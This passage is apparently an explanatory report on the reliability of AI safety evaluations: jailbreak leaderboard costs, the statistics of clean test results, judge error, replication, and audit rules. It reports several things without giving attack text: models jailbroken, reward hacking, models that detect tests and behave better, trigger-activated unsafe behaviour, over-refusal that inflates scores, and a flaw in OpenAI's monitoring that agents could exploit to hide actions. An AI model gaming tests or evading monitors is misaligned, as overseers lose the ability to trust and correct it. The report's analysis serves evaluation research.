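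| Target | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

FAR.AI's launch article, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the spread in cost as more than a hundredfold. That is true for Grok, where the ratio is about 245, but not for Gemini, where it is about 51. The $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini are the team's average spending per universal jailbreak found. The $14,200 for the other two models is a statistical lower bound, because the team found no universal jailbreaks on them. If one exists, the researchers are 95% confident that an attacker using their method would have to spend at least that much to find it.

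### Which differences are too large to be errors

Random variation in which attacks were chosen can't explain FAR.AI's main result. The 1,000 random attacks are a sample from a much larger pool of combinations, so they can be used to estimate how common universal jailbreaks are in that pool. The 95% intervals are about 5% to 8% for Grok, 1.1% to 2.8% for Gemini, and 0 to 0.4% for both Claude and GPT. The Grok and Gemini intervals don't overlap with each other or with the other two, so Grok and Gemini differ from each other and from Claude and GPT, which are tied. In biology, all four are tied because the random search found no universal jailbreak on any of them.

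The automated judge is a more serious source of doubt. Timm and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on 600 responses and found that it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the unsuccessful attempts and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. False alarms at that rate could hardly lift a useless attack to the threshold of 54 successes in 72 requests, let alone hundreds of such attacks. But at the average miss rate, an attack that works on 90% of requests would register at about 69% and fall short of the threshold, so a model with no recorded universal jailbreak could still have a few.

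Nobody knows the judge's miss rate for Claude or GPT models, because the labelled sample contained no successful attacks on them. It included 100 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and 100 from GPT-5.5, both older than the models in the table, and the human reviewers agreed that all of these attacks had failed. The judge may have missed some successes, so the true counts for Claude and GPT could be above zero. But misses would explain the whole gap only if the judge missed far more successes on these models than it did on Grok and Gemini.

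The four models' test conditions weren't quite identical, although the launch article says they were. In the first screening, Claude and GPT used a medium level of reasoning, and Grok and Gemini used a high level. According to Timm and colleagues, more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference should have put Claude and GPT, the two models that resisted jailbreaking, at a disadvantage.

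The team also estimated what an attacker would spend to find and confirm a single universal jailbreak. The median across the five domains was $164 for Grok and $393 for Gemini. If the attacker skips the cheap screening and tests every attack in full, the figures rise to $925 and about $3,300, and the gap to the other two models is at least 15-fold for Grok but only about fourfold for Gemini. The order of the models stayed the same under every assumption the team tried, but the size of the cost gap is less certain.

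The random and expert attacks also pointed to the same weaknesses. The rank correlation between their success rates was 0.93 across the ten combinations of domain and model for Grok and Gemini. This is weaker support than an independent replication would give, because both kinds of attack used the same techniques and judge.

Some gaps on public leaderboards are less reliable. On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing its task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, across 25 scenarios. If the scenarios count equally, cheating every time in one of them adds 4 points to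 a model's rate. A single unusual scenario could therefore explain the gap between Astra and Claude, but explaining the gap between Astra and Gemini would take at least 16.

### What identical treatment leaves open

MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, takes the boldest version of this view. Its *jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* proposes a "Resilience Gap", the fall in a system's rate of safe responses when testers add known jailbreaks. It presents identical evaluators and grade bands as a way "to ensure strict comparability".

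Treating systems identically makes a comparison repeatable but, as Chouldechova and colleagues argue, not necessarily valid. One reason is that a shared formula can give the better score to the less safe system. Suppose one system gives safe responses 99% of the time without an attack and 80% under attack, while another goes from 60% to 55%. The second has the smaller Resilience Gap, 5 points against 19, but it fails more than twice as often under attack.

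SimpleAudit's responsiveness test has a similar limit. It uses two versions of each model that differ in whether they refuse, and Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that this covers only one kind of safety. The museum is worried about flattery and invented facts, which have little to do with refusals. An altered chatbot might flatter visitors as much as the original, so an instrument could pass the test and still be unable to detect flattery. To check that an instrument can detect flattery, the museum would need two versions of a chatbot known to differ in how much they flatter.

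A system can also look safe by refusing so much that it becomes less useful. When FAR.AI sent its harmful requests to Claude Fable 5 without any jailbreak, Anthropic's service blocked all of them before the model generated a response. The safeguards worked, and the result shows that the leaderboard compares whole services, including their filters. But FAR.AI's report gives no results for harmless questions on the same subjects, and a service that refused every question about chemistry would do just as well. *Fortress*, a benchmark from Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one. It reports both a model's risk score and how often the model refuses the harmless prompts.

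FAR.AI's results also depend on the kind of attacker the test represents. Its judge checked whether responses were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct, so $58 is the cost of getting detailed answers, which may not be useful. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that FAR.AI deliberately didn't make the test as hard as possible. It leaves out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker revises each attempt based on the target's response. Timm and colleagues say these cost more but can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Including them might reveal a smaller gap between the four models, as happened when GPT-5 became SimpleAudit's auditor.

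## The view that the strength of the evidence can be calculated

Bandana Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, answers both of these views in a July 2026 preprint. Kaur accepts Chouldechova and colleagues' criticisms, but thinks it is an overcorrection to conclude that safety tests are nearly worthless. Kaur also argues that fixing the instrument isn't enough, since a perfectly repeatable test can still be far too small to reveal a rare harm. Kaur uses the number of trials and the failure rate at issue to calculate which claims a given test could support.

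The preprint has one author, Kaur, who describes the mathematics as elementary, so readers can check the formulas themselves. The failure rates are harder to check because Kaur has to assume them based on sparse published estimates.

### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose the museum would accept a chatbot that gives away a ticket in 0.5% of conversations, but not one that does so in 1%. It tests its chatbot in 138 conversations, and the chatbot gives away no tickets. An acceptable chatbot would produce this result about 50% of the time, and an unacceptable one about 25% of the time. The likelihood ratio is the second probability divided by the first, or 0.5. The museum should therefore halve its prior odds that the chatbot is unacceptable. If those odds were even, the probability that the chatbot is unacceptable falls from 50% to 33%.

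More generally, let *p*ᵤ be the failure rate of an unacceptable system and *p*ₛ that of an acceptable one. A single trial is clean with probability 1 − *p*ᵤ for the first and 1 − *p*ₛ for the second. If the *n* trials are independent, these probabilities multiply, and a clean result has the likelihood ratio

Λ₀ = [(1 − *p*ᵤ)/(1 − *p*ₛ)]^*n*

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and smaller ratios are stronger evidence for the acceptable rate. To find how many clean trials it takes to reach a chosen ratio τ, set Λ₀ equal to τ and solve for *n*:

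*n* = ln τ / ln[(1 − *p*ᵤ)/(1 − *p*ₛ)] ≈ −ln τ / (*p*ᵤ − *p*ₛ)

Kaur usually sets the acceptable rate at half the unacceptable one, because a 50% reduction is what safety reports most often claim. The number of clean trials needed is then:

| Effect on the odds of an unacceptable system | Unacceptable rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
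| Divided by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divided by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough for a clean result to divide the odds that a system is unacceptable by ten when the failure rate at issue is 1%. When the rate is 0.1%, an unacceptable system would pass without a failure 59% of the time and an acceptable one 77% of the time, a ratio of 0.77. A clean result would then lower a 50% probability that the system is unacceptable only to about 44%.

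How small the ratio should be depends on the harm a mistake would do and on the odds before the test, so two people can agree on the evidence in a test and still disagree about whether it is enough. Kaur sets the threshold at τ = 1/(*L* × *O*₀), where *L* is the harm of releasing an unacceptable system relative to that of an unnecessary delay, and *O*₀ is the odds, before the test, that the system is unacceptable. A regulator who thinks a wrongful release is 100 times as harmful as a delay, and who starts from even odds, needs a ratio of 0.01, or 915 clean trials at the 1% rate. One who starts from odds of ten to one in the system's favour needs a ratio of 0.1, or 458 clean trials.

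Kaur defines a test's evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result could move the odds within a fixed testing budget. Evidence of safety and evidence of danger have separate ceilings. A clean result is the strongest evidence of safety that a pass-or-fail test can give, so Λ₀ sets that ceiling. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, even a clean result can't halve the odds if the harm's rate is below about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. Nobody has measured most of the rates, so Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm is this rare, but recommends other kinds of evidence for any that is. The budget is also an assumption. If automation allowed a million prompts, the threshold rate would be ten times lower.

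A clean result of any size supports an upper bound on the failure rate. With *n* clean trials, the 95% bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* (the rule of three). For 520 clean prompts, the bound is 0.57%, or one in 174. This calculation doesn't require choosing two hypotheses. It comes from medicine. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts a 1983 warning from that field, by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, that observing no events doesn't mean there is no risk. Kaur wants developers to publish the bound instead of just reporting that they saw no harmful outputs.

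### One failure in 520 prompts

If exactly one of the *n* trials fails, the likelihood ratio is

Λ₁ = (*p*ᵤ/*p*ₛ) × [(1 − *p*ᵤ)/(1 − *p*ₛ)]^(*n* − 1)

With 520 prompts and an acceptable rate of half the unacceptable one, the two possible results compare as follows:

| Unacceptable rate | Ratio for a clean result | Ratio for one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.2% | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
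| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

At 0.1%, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean result, because it multiplies the odds of an unacceptable system by 1.54, while a clean result would have divided them by only 1.3. At 1%, according to Kaur, the clean result "outweighs" the failure.

That wording could suggest that a clean test cancels out an observed failure, which the calculation doesn't show. A system with the unacceptable rate of 1% should fail about five times in 520 prompts, and one with the acceptable rate two or three times. A single failure is below both expected counts, so it also favours the acceptable rate, though less strongly than no failures would. A single failure favours the unacceptable rate, but less strongly than a clean test favours the acceptable one, only when the unacceptable rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

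The table also makes a single failure look like weaker evidence than it often is. It assumes that an unacceptable system fails only twice as often as an acceptable one, so one failure can at most double the odds that a system is unacceptable, however rare the harm. If an acceptable system instead failed a hundredth as often as an unacceptable one, and the unacceptable system's failure rate were 0.1%, one failure in 520 prompts would multiply the odds by about 60. The hundredfold difference is probably the more sensible assumption for a harm that a safe system should almost never produce.

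To assess whether a system can fail at all, as distinct from how often it fails, Kaur compares the hypothesis that it can produce a particular harmful output with the hypothesis that no method could elicit that output. If testers would almost certainly get the failure from a capable system, and would wrongly report a reproduced failure from an incapable one with probability ε, the likelihood ratio of such a report is about 1/ε, or 100 when ε is 1%. If they would get the failure from a capable system only half the time, the ratio is 50, which is still strong evidence.

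A clean result has a likelihood ratio close to 1 on whether a system can produce an output at all, because a system that can but rarely does would usually pass too. More clean trials rule out lower failure rates, but never every rate above zero. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, similarly concludes that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a system can do, but not upper bounds.

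### Why a high success rate can be uninformative

The same reasoning applies to attackers who adapt as they go. Let *q*₁ be the probability that a whole attack campaign breaks an unacceptable system, and *q*₀ the probability that it breaks an acceptable one. If *n* independent campaigns all fail, the likelihood ratio is [(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]^*n*.

Kaur illustrates this with invented rates. If a campaign breaks 90% of unacceptable systems and 10% of acceptable ones, the ratio for a failed campaign is 0.1/0.9, so one failure divides the odds that the system is unacceptable by nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same at the 0.1% rate. If the campaign still breaks 90% of unacceptable systems but also breaks 85% of acceptable ones, the ratio is 0.1/0.15, and even five failed campaigns divide the odds by only 7.6. If it breaks 90% of both, failed campaigns provide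 no evidence, however many the testers run.

The success rate against unacceptable systems is 90% in all three cases, so that rate alone can't determine how strong the evidence from an attack is, whether the attack succeeds or fails. A success multiplies the odds that the system is unacceptable by 9 in the first case and by 1.06 in the second.

The UK AI Security Institute's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. Breaking a system therefore did not distinguish it from the others. But the expert time they needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. A campaign with a time limit between those two times would usually break one model and fail on the other, so it would distinguish them well.

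To use the formula, testers have to estimate both rates. For *q*₁ they need a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous behaviour. Kaur says that AI laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. The Qwen models that Gautam's team altered to remove refusals could serve as positive controls for some harms. Estimating *q*₀ is harder, because it requires a system that everyone agrees is acceptable. If testers can only put an upper limit on *q*₀, using that limit will understate the evidence in a clean result, which is safer than overstating it.

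They also have to count trials correctly. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one campaign, not a hundred trials. Kaur thinks people are most likely to misuse the framework in an evaluator's favour by counting each message as a separate trial.

### Eight test suites

Kaur applied the formulas to eight widely used evaluation suites and named five of them: XSTest (250 prompts), StrongREJECT (313), HarmBench (400), AdvBench (520) and a subset of SafetyBench (2,100). By one standard, a suite is large enough if a system with a given failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing it with no failures. That takes 299 prompts for a failure rate of 1%, which seven of the eight suites have, and 2,995 for a rate of 0.1%, which none of them has. A system that fails on 0.1% of prompts would have a 12% chance of passing the SafetyBench subset with no failures,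 59% for AdvBench and 73% for StrongREJECT.

Comparing two models takes more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction from 1% to 0.5%, testers would need about 3,700 prompts for each model. The suites' actual chances of detecting it ranged from 15% to 59%.

The audit assessed the suites' size but not their quality. In the calculations, Kaur assumed the same failure rates for all of them and varied only the number of prompts. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless and designed to catch models that refuse too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. A perfect score on either would be little evidence of whether a model resists harmful requests.

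The calculations also use the size of the whole suite, although audits often report results by category. If a suite of 500 prompts covers ten categories equally, each category has 50. At a failure rate of 1%, a clean result in one category then has a ratio of 0.78, which makes it about as weak as the evidence from 520 clean prompts at a failure rate of 0.1%.

### Trials that aren't independent

The formulas treat every prompt as a fresh, independent trial, but benchmark authors often write many prompts from the same template, and a model that handles one will probably handle the others. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size,

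*n*_eff = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ],

where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts are worth about 153. At the 1% rate, that would still be enough to halve the odds, but not to divide them by ten. Kaur regards the adjustment as approximate and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

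Sampling several responses to each prompt causes a similar problem. In its model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts, and Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many were harmful. If all the harmful responses came from those four prompts, the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

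Agents that work through a task in stages are also harder to assess, because what they can achieve depends on what happens after a mistake. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, reanalysed a test of Google's Gemini 1.0 models on a four-step task. The original testers had started each model ten times at each step, and it had failed all 40 times, which is a clean result for safety. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts at individual steps an agent could make in use before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%. The number is 185 if every mistake sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

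The gap arises because 40 clean results, at the 97.5% confidence level used, still allow a success rate of about 8.8% at every step. An agent that loses its progress must succeed four times in a row, with a probability of about 0.006% from any given start, while one that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total. Both answers assume that the agent does no better in use than it did in the test, which Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues say the test can't establish.

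### Judges, deployment and models that detect tests

Kaur's results also hold only for a fixed scoring rule. A stricter judge that counts borderline responses as failures raises the failure rate, so testers need fewer clean trials to reach a given standard, but the resulting claim is about borderline and severe failures combined. If 520 responses contain nothing even borderline, the upper bound is 0.57% for borderline and severe failures alike. To say anything stronger about severe failures, testers would have to know how much rarer they are. A judge that misses failures increases the number of trials needed. With a miss rate of 24%, about what FAR.AI found for its judge, halving the odds at the 1% rate takes 182 trials instead of 138.

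A clean result also applies only to the kind of prompts in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. But most of those users weren't attempting attacks, so the comparison doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

If a model can recognise a test and behave better during it, more prompts may add little evidence, because the same shift in behaviour affects all of its answers. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyses a model that is unsafe only on certain trigger inputs, which are rare in testing but common in use. If a fraction ε of test inputs are triggers, a tester needs about 1/ε queries on average to find one. In the worst case, choosing queries based on earlier answers doesn't help, because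 the triggers are scattered at random and the answers give no information about where they are.

Real failures may be less random than that, and Kaur acknowledges that the boundary would move if adaptive testers could find rare harms with far fewer queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) partly gets around the boundary by estimating the probability that each prompt would produce the harmful output, even if it hadn't yet done so, instead of recording only a pass or a fail. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of prompts grew, so the team could fit a line to the top ten and extend it. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the prompts in use, and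 that attackers don't adapt to the model.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate even smaller probabilities, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They split a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-100,000 event can be split into five steps that each have a one-in-ten chance, given the step before, and a tester can estimate each step from a modest sample. But their experiments used very small models of one to four layers, required access to the models' internal workings, and predicted single words, not harmful behaviour.

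## What an independent re-run requires

Kaur's calculations assume that the count of failures is correct. A second team still has to check it, and what they need depends on which part of the result is in doubt. To check the judge's verdicts, they need the transcripts and the rubric. To check the target's behaviour, they need the same version of the target and a record of most of the decisions the first team made.

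### Five checks, from the smallest change to the largest

Starting with the check that changes least makes sense because any difference in results then has few possible explanations. Suppose the museum hires a second team to check the finding that its chatbot flattered visitors in 9 of 20 conversations.

The team first re-scores the 20 stored transcripts. Using the same judge shows whether its verdicts are stable, and using a different one shows whether they depend on the judge. Matching totals can hide disagreements about individual conversations. If one judge flags conversations 1 to 9 and another flags 5 to 13, both give a failure rate of 45%, but they agree on only five failures. Nguyen and colleagues advise checking individual verdicts against labels that people assigned independently. They also point out that a disagreement doesn't show which judge is wrong, since the two may define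 success differently.

Re-scoring is harder to interpret if the audit allowed many attempts at each goal. Some attacks stop as soon as the judge reports a success, so if a stricter judge rejects that success, there are no later attempts to score and the new rate may be too low. A lenient judge can make the rate too high. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of unsuccessful responses and each goal has 50 responses, it could count about 39.5% of goals as successes even if no attack worked. The same judge would look very accurate on single responses, so the second team has to check the whole procedure that turns many responses into one verdict.

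Next, the team re-runs the audit on the same version of the chatbot, which shows how much the score varies by chance. If the conversations are independent and the true failure rate is about 35%, two runs of 20 will differ by four or more failures about a quarter of the time. A second result of 5 in 20 would then be unremarkable. But the scenarios are the same in both runs, and the chatbot may always fail on some and never on others. If it had failed on the same nine scenarios in every earlier run, a drop to five would suggest that something had changed. To tell whether a difference is due to chance, the team needs each scenario's outcome over several runs. A re-run also repeats any mistake in the instrument, so it can't reveal one.

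The team can then rebuild the instrument from the written report, without using the original code. This can reveal a programming error or a choice that the report left out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced AI models, says replication often uncovers subtle problems, such as errors in the original implementation or a model's sensitivity to small changes in a prompt. A faithful rebuild still repeats any flaw in the design, such as invented visitors who don't resemble real ones.

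To test the claim more broadly, the team writes its own scenarios. If it also finds that the chatbot flatters visitors, the finding doesn't depend on one team's scenarios. The two failure rates needn't match, however. The teams sampled different conversations, so 45% and 20% could both be correct.

Finally, the team can apply the original scenarios to another chatbot to see how far the finding extends.

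These rules cover the main ways in which a check can disagree with the original result:

| Disagreement | What to conclude | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The same judge reverses many of its verdicts | The verdicts are too unstable for a precise rate | Have people label the disputed transcripts and a random sample of the others |
| Two judges give different scores | The score depends on the judge | Compare their definitions of failure, then check both against human labels |
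| A re-run on the same version gives a different rate | Either chance or an unrecorded change could explain it | Compare the results scenario by scenario and add runs |
| A rebuilt instrument gives a different rate | If chance can't explain it, the report is incomplete or one implementation has an error | Give both implementations the same inputs and find where they diverge |
| New attacks succeed where the first team found nothing | The system can fail, and the clean result doesn't extend to these attacks | Confirm the failure and narrow the original claim |
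| New attacks fail where the first team succeeded | The original failure stands | Compare the teams' time, access and expertise |
| An attack fails after a model update | The original finding still holds for the old version | Test both versions side by side |
| An attack fails on a different model | The result concerns only that model | Report the two models separately |

A few unsuccessful attempts to reproduce a single reported failure aren't enough to dismiss it. A chatbot that fails in a scenario once in 20 tries on average has a 36% chance of getting through 20 more tries without a failure. The second team would need 59 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the failure again.

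After an update, the second team learns most if it can still test the old version. If the old version still fails and the new one doesn't, the update probably caused the change. If neither fails, chance or a change in the instrument is the more likely explanation. Even when only the new version resists, the developer may have blocked just one wording, so the team should try variants before reporting that the developer has fixed the weakness. If the old version is no longer available, nobody can repeat the original test, and its result is weak evidence about the new version.

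### The record to keep

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published a minimum record that would let another researcher check an attack success rate and repeat the evaluation. Its main entries are these:

| Record | Contents | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Success definition | Whether success means a policy violation, a response that isn't a refusal, useful help or a completed task | Two teams count different things |
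| Counting rule | Whether the rate counts responses or goals, and how it weights categories | The same data can give several rates |
| Goal texts | Wording, source, category and the rule for selecting them | The second team tests different requests |
| Target | Model version, system prompt, sampling settings and random seeds | Nobody can tell whether the target has changed |
| Attack | Code version, settings, limit on attempts, stopping rule and the attacker's access | The second team gives the attack more or fewer chances |
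| Judge | Model version, prompt, settings, success threshold and the code that extracts the score | A change of judge looks like a change in the target |
| Logs | Every prompt and response in order, with scores, failed calls and retries | Re-scoring is impossible |
| Baseline | Results for plain requests with the same number of attempts | Gains from repetition look like gains from the attack |

The definition of a successful attack may have to vary by category. Harassing text may be harmful in itself, but help with a crime may count as a success only if it is correct and usable. Using one definition for every category could therefore make the category scores misleading.

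The record should also include human labels and the results of several complete runs. A hundred responses to each request within one run don't show how much the result would change if the team repeated the whole procedure.

Nguyen and colleagues don't claim to have all these records for their own experiments. They report that the thesis behind the paper doesn't fully specify which responses each judge received, and that its scoring formula omits a step. The judge's ratings for specificity and convincingness each run from 1 to 5. For a response that isn't a refusal, the published method converts the two ratings *s* and *c* into

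*z* = (*s* + *c* − 2)/8,

and the study counts a score above 0.5 as a success. A second team that didn't know about the conversion might simply divide the sum by 10. A response rated 3 on both scales would then score 0.6 instead of 0.5, and a failed attack would become a successful one. If many responses are of middling quality, this small omission could noticeably change the success rate.

### Targets that change and attacks that are unsafe to publish

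Even a complete record is of limited use if the target has changed. Most leading models run on the developer's servers, and users never receive a copy. The developer can replace the model without changing its name, edit its system prompt, adjust its filters or change the software that runs it. Outside testers may not be told about these changes, and they see only the responses. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testers with this kind of access can't study a system's input and output filters separately from the rest of the system. If an attack stops working, they can't tell whether the model has improved or a filter now catches the prompt.

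The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that replication may need a nearly identical version of the model and complete documentation, which are often difficult to obtain. Testers can reduce the problem by recording the exact version name and the time of every query. They can also send a fixed set of harmless control prompts at the start and end of an audit, and again before a re-run. A marked shift in the answers suggests that the system has changed, though stable answers don't prove that it hasn't. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters, testers can keep a copy. The three models in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues were open-weight, so a second team could test the same targets years later.

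A second team needs the exact text of the attacks to repeat a test, but publishing it could help someone misuse the system. Publication also lets the developer block the prompts or train on them, which makes the test less useful for later versions. Withholding the text protects users but requires readers to trust the first team's results. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that perfect reproducibility may be infeasible when disclosing the techniques would reveal sensitive information or a company's intellectual property.

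A compromise is to publish the scoring rules and the outcome of every attempt, but share the attack texts and full transcripts only with an outside team under a confidentiality agreement. Any reader could then recalculate the rates, and the outside team could repeat the test. How much to withhold depends on the harm that publication could cause. The museum could safely publish its flattery scenarios, but a working method for getting weapons advice from a public chatbot could be dangerous to release.

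### Who can check the result

The checks also require different kinds of access. Casper and colleagues define black-box access as the ability to send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the model's internal workings and the ability to train it further, and outside-the-box access covers material such as code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Black-box access can be enough to re-run an audit of a hosted model, if the second team has the instrument. Rebuilding a developer's test requires its documentation. A team that devises its own attacks can search more powerfully with white-box access, so a clean result with that access is stronger evidence than one obtained only by sending prompts. Casper and colleagues therefore conclude that readers can't properly interpret an audit without knowing what access and methods the auditors used.

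Developers have recently given some evaluators a good deal of access but restricted what they can publish. METR, a nonprofit that tests the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, began a pilot in February 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

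In June, METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had tested both as released and in a "railfree" version. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. METR tried to measure the length of software tasks the model could complete, but the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat. To check that measurement, a reader would need the transcripts as well as the final number.

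In a later pilot with still deeper access, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to work inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises.

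The researchers found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

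Outsiders can therefore trust some of the pilot's results more than others. OpenAI's statement that it patched the vulnerabilities is some confirmation that they existed, since a company has little reason to announce repairs to faults it doesn't have. But outsiders have only OpenAI's word that the patches work. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* also reports the researchers' estimate that 75% to 94% of the internal traffic from agents based on OpenAI's more powerful models was eligible for monitoring. Outsiders can't recalculate that range without the underlying data. A new visit couldn't check the estimate either, because it concerned the monitoring system as it was on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding that system during the pilot.

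In another case, the target is available but the record of the original test isn't. In October 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Humane Intelligence, an AI safety company, ran a two-day exercise in which about 40 AI researchers attacked several AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, citing WIRED, reports that they found 139 new ways to bypass the systems' safeguards. NIST had not published the report when the article appeared in 2025. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had held it back to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST declined to comment.

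One of the targets was Meta's Llama, an open-weight model, so a second team might well be able to obtain the same version. But without the report, that team can't tell which attacks succeeded, how many attempts they took, or what the organisers counted as a new method, so the count of 139 new methods is almost useless for judging how safe the systems were. The exercise also tested NIST's list of AI risks, and some of its categories were reportedly too vague to use. That finding could have helped later teams define their categories better.

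### What rules and standards require

Current rules and standards mostly call for outsiders to review a developer's work or run their own tests. They seldom require anyone to repeat a test and compare the results.

The Frontier Model Forum divides outside assessments of safety claims into confirmation and robustness. Confirmation examines the developer's own assessment. It may include replication testing, or it may only review the methods or the reasoning that leads from the results to a safety claim. Replicating selected results, such as surprising ones or those close to a danger threshold, is more common than replicating the whole set. In a robustness assessment, assessors use their own methods, as the museum's second team did when it wrote new scenarios. The Forum says it is describing its members' practices, not prescribing standards, so developers are not obliged by any of this to commission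 a replication.

NIST's Risk Management Framework is also voluntary. Casper and colleagues say it offers recommendations for auditing a system's design and reliable operation. The framework doesn't require companies that follow it to have anyone replicate their results.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has a safety and security chapter for models that could pose risks to society at large. Developers that sign the code must ensure that their evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. They must give evaluation teams enough computing power for re-runs and, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

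The code also requires evaluations by qualified independent outsiders, unless the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model or the developer has searched early and failed to find a qualified evaluator. Developers may not store or analyse the outsiders' test inputs and outputs without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass a particular test. These provisions don't require the outsiders to repeat the developer's own tests, so even a reproducible evaluation may never be reproduced.

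Signing the Code of Practice is optional. Developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying rules, including by requesting access to models, on 2 August 2026.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require annual independent audits from 2028. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models exceed a set amount of training computation. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls it the only US AI law that requires third-party audits.

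An audit under the Act is a review of compliance. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on managing catastrophic risk, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The audit provisions don't require the auditor to attack a model or repeat a test. They could still lead to replication indirectly, because the Act requires developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If a developer promised independent replication in its framework, the auditor would have to check whether it had kept that promise.

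The Act gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need, but developers may require them to read the materials on site and may restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. According to DLA Piper, no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version. The developer must keep that version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. The audit provisions don't require it to keep the test transcripts, which a later team would need to re-score the results.

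## Whether a second team obtains the same result

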